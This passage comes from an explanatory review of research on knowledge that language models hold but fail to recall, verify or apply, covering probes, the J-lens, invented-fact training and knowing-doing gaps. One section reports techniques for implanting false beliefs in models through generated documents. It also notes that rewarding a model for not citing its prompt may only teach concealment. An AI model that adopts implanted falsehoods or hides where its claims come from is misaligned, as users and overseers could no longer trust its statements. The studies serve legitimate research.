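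The probe was less useful for improving the models' answers. Their usual answers were correct 21.2% of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised this only to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the 1,000 had always included the correct answer. The main obstacle was that the models sometimes failed to generate a correct answer that the probe would have chosen.

These are small models from 2024, which Gekhman and colleagues chose because the experiment needed so much computing. The gap varies fourfold even among three models of similar size, so it would be unsafe to assume any particular figure for the much larger models people use today.

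### What the probe adds

A probe learns from labelled examples that the model never had. In *Inside-Out*, these examples came from 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The researchers removed test questions from the training set, so the probe could not have learned from it who makes the Volvo B58. But the probe could learn which pattern of activity tends to accompany a correct answer. The model may never use that pattern, just as Stalnaker's machine never uses the evenness that one of its parts registers.

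The probe may also have learned partly to recognize tidy wording rather than correctness. The correct answers in its training set had to match the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones came from a setting that makes unusual answers more likely. This could have raised the scores somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain most of the result, because it wouldn't help the probe rank "Volvo Buses" above an equally tidy "BMW".

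Researchers can check for such problems with a control task, in which they keep the same inputs but replace the real labels with arbitrary ones. For example, they might decide by coin toss whether each company name counts as "correct" and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe reaches 85% accuracy on new questions and the real probe reaches 90%, most of the real probe's success may come from its ability to learn names. If the second probe reaches only 52%, the model's activity is more likely to reflect the real distinction. Success on the training examples is weak evidence, because a probe with as many weights as examples can fit almost any labels.

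Another check is to train a classifier on the text alone, as Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did in *Structured but Silent*, a study of what models register about a user's request. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether that information needs further working out, and whether the request would change anything in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no further work, and changes nothing. Probes on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 test requests. The same models succeeded for only 54–69% when asked to state the labels.

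Three classifiers that saw only the text, with no access to the four models' activity, scored 83–86%. One of them just counted words and pairs of words, yet it beat all four models' stated labels by at least 13 points. It had learned from 1,600 labelled examples, whereas the models were given a description of the labels and four examples. Much of the gap could therefore come from the amount of teaching rather than from information that the models have but cannot put into words. Teaching would matter especially for labels that followed the researchers' own conventions, such as classing "find a hotel" by its verb and not by what the user probably wants.

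The probes picked up something beyond wording. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 misleading requests. One, about a report titled "Current Stock", asks for a number of cables that the request already states. The probes got 58–62% of these requests right, and the text classifiers got 36–39%. The researchers acknowledge that other prompts might close the gap between probes and stated labels, and that they did not test whether models use this information when choosing a tool. The study concerns what a model works out from a request, so it is only indirect evidence about stored facts.

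### Probes on a model's own answers

A probe that detects a general sign of truth should also work on new kinds of statement. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but they produced many of the false statements by putting random words into a template, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and then ran a harder version.

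On the original statements, the best probe on Llama 2 7B was right 83% of the time. When the false versions were ones the model itself found plausible, the best accuracy was 77%. The researchers then had the model answer many trivia questions ten times each and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. On these, probe accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%, depending on the layer, while guessing would give about 50%. Probes on an older model, OPT 6.7B, did no better.

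This result limits what probes can show, but it does not contradict *Inside-Out*. Both models were already old in 2025, and questions that a model gets right half the time leave out the facts it recalls most reliably. Servedio and colleagues also tested each probe on questions from a quiz site that was not a source of its training data, whereas the *Inside-Out* probe was trained on the same four kinds of question it was tested on. A probe may learn to recognize a correct manufacturer from a model's activity without learning anything that applies to trivia in general. Servedio and colleagues cite earlier work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, which found that signs of truth carry over poorly from one task to another.

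### Hidden knowledge as a missing cue

Another interpretation is that hidden knowledge is simply recall that depends on context. In the 1,000 failed attempts at a question, each model received the same wording in the same prompt. This is one row of an access table, sampled 1,000 times, so it shows how reliably that cue fails but not whether other cues would work. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, models could often give an answer after the opening of a Wikipedia article when a bare question had failed, and thinking helped them recall other answers.

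On both readings, if a probe that was not trained on a fact puts the right answer first, the model must contain something that favours that answer, although this might be related information (a person's nationality makes some spouses' names more likely than others) and not the fact itself. The readings differ on why the model fails to give the answer. Researchers could retry the questions in the 9% with new wordings, with background text that omits the answer, or with time to think. If the models then succeeded, the answer would have been accessible to them, and only the original question would have failed to draw it out. If only the answer itself worked as a cue, the models would be like the students who could recognise a pair but not recall it, and the probe would be detecting a very weak form of recognition.

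### Internal content that a model can report

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by changing the activity and seeing whether the answer changes, much as others used light to reactivate labelled cells in mice. A team at Anthropic did this in a study of which internal content a model can put into words, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026).

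Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, needs no labelled examples. For each layer, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the model's activity would affect its final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. In symbols, *J* is the average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h*. They multiply the current activity by *J*, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, to get a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. A high score means that the activity would, in an average context, make the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Each word has its own direction in the model's activity, and the researchers call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the J-space a "reportable subframe".

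In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The word "soccer" scored highly on the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

That could be true simply because the lens is designed to find activity that leads to words. So the researchers recorded the model's overall activity for many concepts without using the lens, and split each recording into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Replacing it with the inside part for another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger outside part, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

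The researchers applied the same test to probes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out the unspoken step "spider". For 90 prompts of this kind, they built a probe for the unspoken concept from the average activity on other prompts that implied it, and again split the probe into a part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer accordingly in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. Most of what this kind of probe detects therefore has little effect on the answer, even when the concept itself matters, so a high probe score is not evidence that the model relies on everything the probe detects.

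Other experiments separated content a model uses from content it can report. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have been using the line length, but no numbers appeared on the lens. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65", but the same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines. The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

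When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared on the lens whether the model was continuing the text or answering questions about it. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, and its example of an author in that language went from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Content can therefore guide a model's current behaviour without being reportable at that moment, and the reverse is also possible.

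The line-length result supports the view that whether knowledge stays hidden depends on context, because the question alone made the information reportable. However, line length and language are properties of the text the model is reading, not facts it stored in training. A stored fact that doesn't appear on the lens when someone asks for it may be a different problem.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each word, except those for words the model was about to produce. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed, but scores on the open questions of TriviaQA fell well below those of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This looks like recognition surviving a loss of recall. But it is only a single dissociation, and the two tests used different questions. It also seems to conflict with the researchers' view that simple factual recall is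 among the tasks that don't need the J-space.

The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears in pieces, if at all. A concept's absence from the lens therefore does not prove that the model could not report it. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what causes content to enter the J-space. One way to study this for stored facts would be to apply the lens to the *Inside-Out* questions that have one-token answers. If the right answer appeared on the lens but a wrong answer was stronger, the failure would be in choosing between answers. If the right answer appeared only after the cue was changed, the failure would be in recall.

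## Training models on invented facts

Even a successful probe does not show whether a fact appeared in a model's training text, or how often. Developers of large models seldom publish this text, and it is too large for anyone to count every mention of one fact. A model that fails a question about a Scottish band may have stored the answer badly, lost it or never been trained on it. Invented facts remove this uncertainty. A researcher who makes up a disease and trains a model on sentences about it knows the exact wording of those sentences and how many times the model was trained on them. Berglund and colleagues used invented composers in this way to study the reversal curse.

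### Reproducing a text without answering questions about it

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each person's six-sentence biography gave these details in the same order. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

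The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they asked the models the same kinds of question about the other half. The models could learn how such questions work from the first half, but could get the answers about the second half only from the biographies.

After reading one biography per person many times, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly. They still answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Larger models and more repetition did not solve the problem, but variety did:

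| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five in different words, with their sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li ran the biographies through each model and trained a probe, a classifier that predicted, for example, the employer from the model's activity at successive points in the text. For the model trained on one standard biography per person, the probe was correct about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it reached almost 100%. The model had linked Meta to a whole sequence of details rather than to Anya, and needed that sequence as a cue. For the model trained on five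 varied biographies per person, the probe could predict all six details almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

The first model had stored Anya's employer by the weak definition used so far, since it could supply the employer when given the right opening. But after training on thousands of questions about other people, it still could not get from her name to her employer, so that link was probably missing rather than just hard to reach. This complicates the results of Calderon and colleagues, who count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it after the opening of a Wikipedia article. A model could pass their test by memorising the article, without having linked the band's name to its bassist.

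The rest of the training data also affects how a model stores a fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about the first half of the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy on the second half rose to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. In another experiment, they added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people who had only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Replacing the extra biographies with general text did not produce a similar gain.

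Allen-Zhu and Li report that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed their results with Llama 7B, a model that already had ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li also found the same pattern in a follow-up with 20 million invented people. But near-total failure is probably unusual in commercial models. Websites describe well-known people in many different ways, and the experiment with extra biographies suggests that this variety also helps models recall facts about people described on only one page. The study therefore provides evidence that a model can store a fact without being able to recall it when asked, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

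### Recognising an answer before recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, used invented facts to track recall and verification during training. They wrote 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One of these facts is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Ten paraphrases of each fact gave them 1,500 training sentences. They then fine-tuned (further trained) eight existing models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. They used two models from each family, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

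The researchers trained the models only on the paraphrases, never on questions. To test recall, they asked what cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. To test verification, they supplied an answer and asked in one version whether it was correct and in another whether it was incorrect, so a model could not do well just by agreeing.

In the first phase, while the models were learning the facts, verification improved before recall in all four families at both sizes. At some points a model verified facts well above chance but could recall almost none. More training usually closed the gap, although Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. The usual measure of training progress, how well a model predicts its training text, improved steadily throughout and did not reveal the gap.

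The second phase trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the facts.

In the third phase, the researchers rewrote every paraphrase with a new answer and continued training. When asked for the cure, the models soon gave the new answer and stopped giving the old one. But when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both. The new sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news often leaves this out too.

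Davidson and colleagues conclude that recall and verification are distinct capabilities. The results of the first two phases do not require that conclusion, because a single scale of strength predicts the same pattern if verification is the easier test. The third phase looks more like evidence of a real separation, but a single scale can explain it too. For example, the old answer might have a strength of 3 and the new one a strength of 4, and the model might accept any answer above 2. It would then accept both when asked about each, but give the new one when a question allows only one answer.

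A stricter test would plot recall against verification at every stage of learning and forgetting, as Stephens and colleagues did with tests of reasoning. If a model had the same level of recall at one point in learning and one point in forgetting, but verified more facts while forgetting, no single strength could explain both points.

The verification test may also have been too easy. Davidson and colleagues describe false pairings of an invented cure with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. A model can reject that pairing from what it already knows about malaria, and may accept the true one because it recognizes both invented names. Nelson avoided a similar problem in his memory experiments by shuffling familiar numbers and nouns into new pairs. Davidson and colleagues did not pair Hoibalbali with another invented disease because the training text did not rule out that it cured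 both. They could instead have asked which of two invented cures the text gave for an invented disease.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Outsiders can't control what large commercial models are trained on, so Davidson and colleagues also tested them on real facts that the internet covers to different degrees. They asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The press reports share prices widely and basketball scores somewhat less, while few people write about old lottery numbers. The false answers used for verification were close to the true ones, with index values off by up to 2% and basketball scores by up to ten points.

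The models often could neither recall nor verify the oldest and least-covered facts. With more coverage, they verified facts more reliably than they recalled them, and with still more they did well at both. Good performance on both tasks began with earlier years for share prices than for basketball scores, and the models never fully achieved it for lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

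Recall and verification scores are not directly comparable, however, because a model that guesses will verify half the answers correctly but almost never guess a share price. If a model can verify a fraction *k* of the facts and tosses a coin for the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice its accuracy minus 1. For the 2013 games, accuracy was 84% and *k* is 68%, which is still well above the 50% recalled. The averages for all three kinds of fact look different:

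| Model | Facts recalled | Verification accuracy | Facts verified without guessing (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |

On average, then, guessing could account for nearly the whole gap. The correction is crude, because models' guesses are not coin flips and some models refused to answer recall questions. Averaging very easy facts with nearly impossible ones could also hide a gap for facts of intermediate difficulty, such as the 2013 games. But the averages alone do not show that large models can verify many facts they cannot recall.

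Raising the thinking effort from low to medium hardly changed recall. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helps, but they compared thinking with no thinking, so the two results are compatible.

Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, to look for the effect of updates. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. The researchers interpret this as a sign that old answers survive an update. If so, songs from earlier weeks should be harder to reject than songs from later ones, which was true for GPT 5.4 but not for Gemini 3 Flash. The models may instead confuse similar facts, as people do when they fail to notice that a question about Noah names Moses.

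### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A model that has learned an invented fact may repeat it without using it elsewhere, or abandon it as soon as it is challenged. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the studies of invented biographies and cures.

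The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model: stating it persuasively in the prompt, editing particular parameters directly, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true.

To test whether models applied the claims, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests stated the claim, so they came close to testing applied knowledge, although the "knowledge" was false and the request for safety rules mentioned temperature. Prompting and documents both led models to use most of the claims, while direct editing mostly failed. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones, so the results may overstate how consistently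 the models used a claim.

The researchers challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Models that had the claim only in the prompt often gave it up, but those trained on documents usually kept it unless it was blatantly false, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In tests on Qwen3 32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made little difference.

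Being able to apply a claim and being able to defend it are different signs of how well a model holds it, and they can conflict within one model. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. An access table can represent this by listing the false law and the true law in separate rows. A single average score for how strongly the model believed the law would hide the difference.

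On most topics, an ordinary probe for truth classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a probe specifically to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, it detected most of them, though not the most plausible ones. This does not prove that the model disbelieved the detected claims, because the probe may have picked up traces of the generated documents' style, which included more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

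Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the benefits of both methods. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, always with the relevant fact in the prompt, and then put new facts in the prompt. On simple questions, the original model treated a new fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. For most kinds of fact, the trained model also drew indirect conclusions almost as often as models trained on that fact alone, but it gave up the fact more easily when challenged.

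Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. Its scores rose on several tests, but they warn that these scores are harder to trust because they had trained the model on nearly what the tests measured. A model can learn to stop citing the prompt without holding the fact any more firmly.

### Facts and procedures in different parts of a model

Brain injuries can destroy the memory of practising a skill but leave the skill intact. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, looked for a similar division between facts and procedures inside language models. Most language models are built from attention and feed-forward layers. Attention moves information between positions in the text. One set of its parameters determines which positions the information comes from, and another determines what information is passed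 on. Feed-forward layers then process the information at each position separately.

Researchers trained one component of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model, at a time while keeping the rest fixed. The procedural task described here was to predict the output of a short computer program, and the factual task was to learn answers to trivia questions.

| Component trained | Program outputs predicted correctly | Trained facts recalled |
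|---|---|---|
| Attention: where to look | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| Attention: what to pass on | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 21.1% | 92.2% |

The order reverses between the two tasks, so no component is simply better at learning. Feed-forward layers have more parameters than either part of attention, which could help them store facts. But in a smaller model trained from scratch, they still stored more per parameter when the researchers equalised the number of parameters being trained. In that experiment, the facts were random sequences of tokens, and the procedure was a method for searching a network of connected points.

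Learning a new procedure also damaged what this smaller model had memorised. The model kept 54% of the stored information when training changed only the "where to look" parameters, 28% when it changed the feed-forward layers and 19% when it changed the "what to pass on" parameters. When the researchers mixed 1% of the old sequences into the new training, retention rose to 76% for the "what to pass on" parameters and 56% for the feed-forward layers. Peng and colleagues infer that feed-forward layers mainly store the sequences, while attention gives access to them, and that repeating a few old sequences can protect access more easily than storage.

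These results support a rough division between factual and procedural learning, although every component could do some of both. They do not separate recall from applied knowledge. The tester asks for the skill of predicting a program's output, so the model does not have to notice that a fact it learned is relevant.

### Relearning after a fact has gone

Researchers could also test models for savings, the faster relearning that people show with forgotten material. They could teach a model that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, train it on unrelated text until it no longer gives the answer, and then compare how many training steps it needs to relearn that fact and to learn a new invented fact of the same kind. They can copy the model to start both measurements from the same state, which is impossible with a person.

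A model may relearn the old fact faster only because the word "Hoibalbali" is no longer new to it. Researchers can test for this, as in Nelson's experiments, by shuffling the old names into new pairs and checking whether the original pairs are easier to learn. Davidson and colleagues did not train their models on the forgotten facts again, but their second phase suggests that there would be some saving, since the models could still verify many facts they no longer recalled.

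Peng and colleagues came close to such a test, but they erased a component instead of training a fact away. They took a model that had memorised random sequences, reset one component to random values, retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences and tested it on the rest. A model cannot work out a random sequence from other random sequences, so anything it recovered must have survived in the components they had not reset.

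After its "where to look" parameters were reset, a model with a light load of memorised sequences recovered 42% of the information that was not in the retraining data. It recovered 35% after a reset of the "what to pass on" parameters and none after a reset of the feed-forward layers. Retraining could not have supplied the missing information, whereas in an ordinary relearning test the training text contains the answer. This method therefore separates storage from access more cleanly than savings can, although recovery fell to 3–5% when the model had memorised nearly four times as much.

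### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments add facts to models that have finished their main training, or use models too small to hold a useful conversation. Davidson and colleagues say they have not tested whether verification also comes before recall when a large model is pretrained. They suspect the gap between the two would be wider, because ordinary text states facts less clearly than their paraphrases do. It could also be narrower, because each of their sentences put the two invented names together, which may have made the pair unusually easy to recognise.

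Invented facts are also isolated from other knowledge. A large model that cannot immediately name the tenth king of Nepal can list the first nine and reach the answer that way, but Hoibalbali is connected only to one disease. Studies of small models may therefore exaggerate how completely a fact becomes inaccessible when one way of recalling it fails. Model size may also matter. The larger models in Davidson and colleagues' study kept more of their ability to verify, and Slocum and colleagues found that larger models held implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

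Fine-tuning on a false fact can also change more than what a model says about that fact. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones. If a model readily accepts an invented cure after such training, this wider change may be part of the reason.

Experiments on small models can show that variety in the training text improves recall, but they cannot measure how many of GPT-5's recall failures come from too little variety. To find out, a developer would have to insert invented facts throughout a large model's pretraining text, at known frequencies and in known wordings, and then test the model on them.

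## Testing whether models apply what they can state

Most tests of invented facts require a model to produce or check an answer. Tests of concepts can go further, because someone who can define a haiku should also be able to recognise one, write one and fix a faulty one.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku; nine came from game theory; and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined the concept and then did three kinds of task. In classification, it judged whether an example fitted the concept. In generation, it wrote an example that met extra constraints. In editing, it changed or completed an example so that it did or did not fit.

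The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers calculated a potemkin rate from the tasks that models got wrong after giving a correct definition. They took the name from Potemkin villages, which were fronts with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that it did not.

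The overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. A model that guesses will get half the classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to give guessing a score of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got 27.5% of these questions wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, so 0.40 means 40% wrong.

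The errors varied greatly with the subject. Averaging the seven models' results and undoing the doubling gives these shares of wrong answers:

| Kind of concept | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Examples of game theory concepts were the easiest for models to classify and the hardest to generate, while the reverse was true of psychological biases. How well a model applies a concept therefore depends heavily on the task.

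Some of the generation tasks are harder than giving a definition. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. For this concept, a model had to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. A person could understand the idea well and still make a mistake in the table. Each model also gave only one response per concept, so the 100% failure rates of two models in game theory are each based on at most nine answers.

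Classification is a fairer comparison because it adds no such constraints, but some of the models' errors on psychological biases may be reasonable disagreements about borderline cases. For these biases, models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct label was the majority view of three psychologists.

### Whether exams for people are valid for models

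An exam contains only a few of the countless questions one could ask about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues also argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

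"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation *f* of a concept as a function that marks every possible example or definition of the concept as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*<sub>h</sub> that agrees with *f*\* on *S* must be *f*\*, so a person who answers every question in it correctly must understand the concept. A model's possible interpretations, *F*<sub>l</sub>, may include some that no person would have, so a model could pass the keystone and still misunderstand the concept. This is called potemkin understanding. An exam based on keystones is therefore valid for models if *F*<sub>l</sub> = *F*<sub>h</sub>.

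The logic is sound, but the experiment assumes that a correct definition is a keystone for people, meaning that anyone who can give one understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a student may define the quadratic formula without convincing anyone that she understands it. Aristotle similarly observed that beginners can string together the phrases of a subject without yet knowing it. Some of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to apply a solution even after being told to use it. If people can define a concept but misapply it, a definition is not a keystone, and a model that does the same may be failing in an ordinary human way.

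To address this, the researchers ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. This improved its later performance only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly. A student with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would do so only 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35% of the time. The paper's formal definition is equally strict. An interpretation that is wrong about a single example differs from *f*\*, so a poet who once miscounts a syllable would not meet the standard.

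Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so their study has no human baseline. Instead, they presented selected examples of errors that they thought a person who understood the concept would not make. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises this omission, although its author suspects that people would get fewer than 20–30% of the answers wrong. The post also appears to halve all three potemkin rates, which makes the models look better at generation and editing than they were. The author's guess about people may be right, but only an experiment could show how much of the models' error rate is specific to models.

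The study is mainly evidence against relying on definitions alone. Even with a human baseline, its results would not invalidate exams in general, because real exams usually include questions that require students to apply what they know, and a model that misclassifies examples would lose marks on those.

Another of their tests checks whether models contradict themselves, so it needs no comparison with people. They asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own work in a separate conversation and asked whether it fitted the concept. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it rejects its own example of a slant rhyme. Halving the paper's doubled scores gives an average contradiction rate of about 11%, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

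In a more general version of the test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded both those answers and copies with a deliberate error. They gave the wrong grade about 31% of the time (a doubled rate of 0.62). The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model might also approve its own wrong answers. This test and the first do not seem to measure one general tendency to incoherence. The most consistent model on the first test, o3-mini, graded wrongly 33% of the time on this one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about 30% of the time on the first test but graded wrongly only 18% of the time here. All these models are old by 2026 standards, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

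### Choosing against a rule the model has just worked out

A model that defines a concept in one conversation and misapplies it in another may not have recalled the definition the second time. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by having a model write out a rule, calculate which action followed from the rule and then act, all in the same answer.

The task was a game in which each of several coloured buttons gives random rewards around its own fixed average. The player has 50 presses and wants the largest total. Pressing the best button so far may mean missing a better one, so a good player also has to explore. A standard rule called UCB, for upper confidence bound, gives each button a value and presses the one with the highest:

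value = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number for that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, red has averaged 0.9 over 16 presses and blue has averaged 0.5 over 4. Red's value is 0.9 + 0.61 = 1.51, and blue's is 0.5 + 1.22 = 1.72. The rule selects blue because the player knows less about it. An unpressed button has an infinite value, so the player always tries new buttons first.

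Schmied and colleagues report that Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, correctly identified the button with the highest value in 87% of its answers. Even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that 89% of calculations were correct and 64% of choices went to a familiar button. In one answer, the model wrote that several untried buttons had infinite values, then said green had the highest value, although it had just calculated green's value as 1.47.

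The 87% may overstate the model's skill at the calculation. In games with ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B typically tried only about 65% of them, so there was usually an untried button left, and working out that its value was infinite required no arithmetic. But this also makes the wrong choice harder to explain by difficulty, since the model only had to compare infinity with 1.47.

The model had written the rule and the values a few lines earlier, so unlike someone with inert knowledge, it did not have to recall anything. A hint that the rule was relevant would have given it no new information. In this respect the failure resembles goal neglect, in which people can explain an instruction but do not follow it. With the model, however, the experimenter can see from the text that the instruction was available when it acted.

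When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, its results came close to those of the UCB rule. The model could therefore choose fairly well between buttons once it had some information about each, and its main problem was leaving some buttons untried.

Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn rewards. They trained versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters on the models' own reasoning and the rewards from the game. Both models came closer to the reward that ideal play would earn, and the 2B model tried 12% more of the buttons. An extra reward for each new button raised the share the 2B model tried from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues say that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap in the 27B model, not in the smaller ones before and after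 training. The smaller models played better, but this could be because they reasoned better, not because they followed their reasoning more closely.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines such errors in more detail, using poker. Models wrote down their chance of winning, the pot odds and a rule for using them, and then made a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call. For example, with a chance of winning of 0.32 and pot odds of 0.20, the model should raise.

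Of the models' errors, 37.8% came from badly misjudging the chance of winning, and 28.8% were borderline cases. In the other 33.4%, the model had plausible numbers and the right rule but announced a decision that did not follow from them. Typically, it described its hand as marginal or weak and played more cautiously than the rule required. The same wrong move can therefore come from a bad estimate or from disregarding a good one, and a tester who scores only the move cannot tell which.

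The gap also appears in newer models, though it can be much smaller. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. The models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but did not choose it in 3.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 9.1% (Qwen 3.6-Plus) of cases. Often a guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the correct one but asked for more information instead of choosing. A model can mention an option without concluding that it is right, so even these figures may include cases where the model had not worked out what to do. Models that chose a treatment more readily had a smaller gap, but often chose the wrong one.

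### Inability, oversight and disregard

A model that fails to use information it can state may be unable to do what the information requires, may not notice that it is relevant, or may disregard it. In the earlier example, a user with a burning chip pan asks for the quickest way to fill a bucket. If the model never connects the request with the rule against putting water on burning oil, it has overlooked the rule's relevance. If it writes the rule in its thinking and then recommends the kitchen tap anyway, it has disregarded the rule. Inability would be more likely if the user asked it to design a fire suppression system for a large kitchen, which takes many steps.

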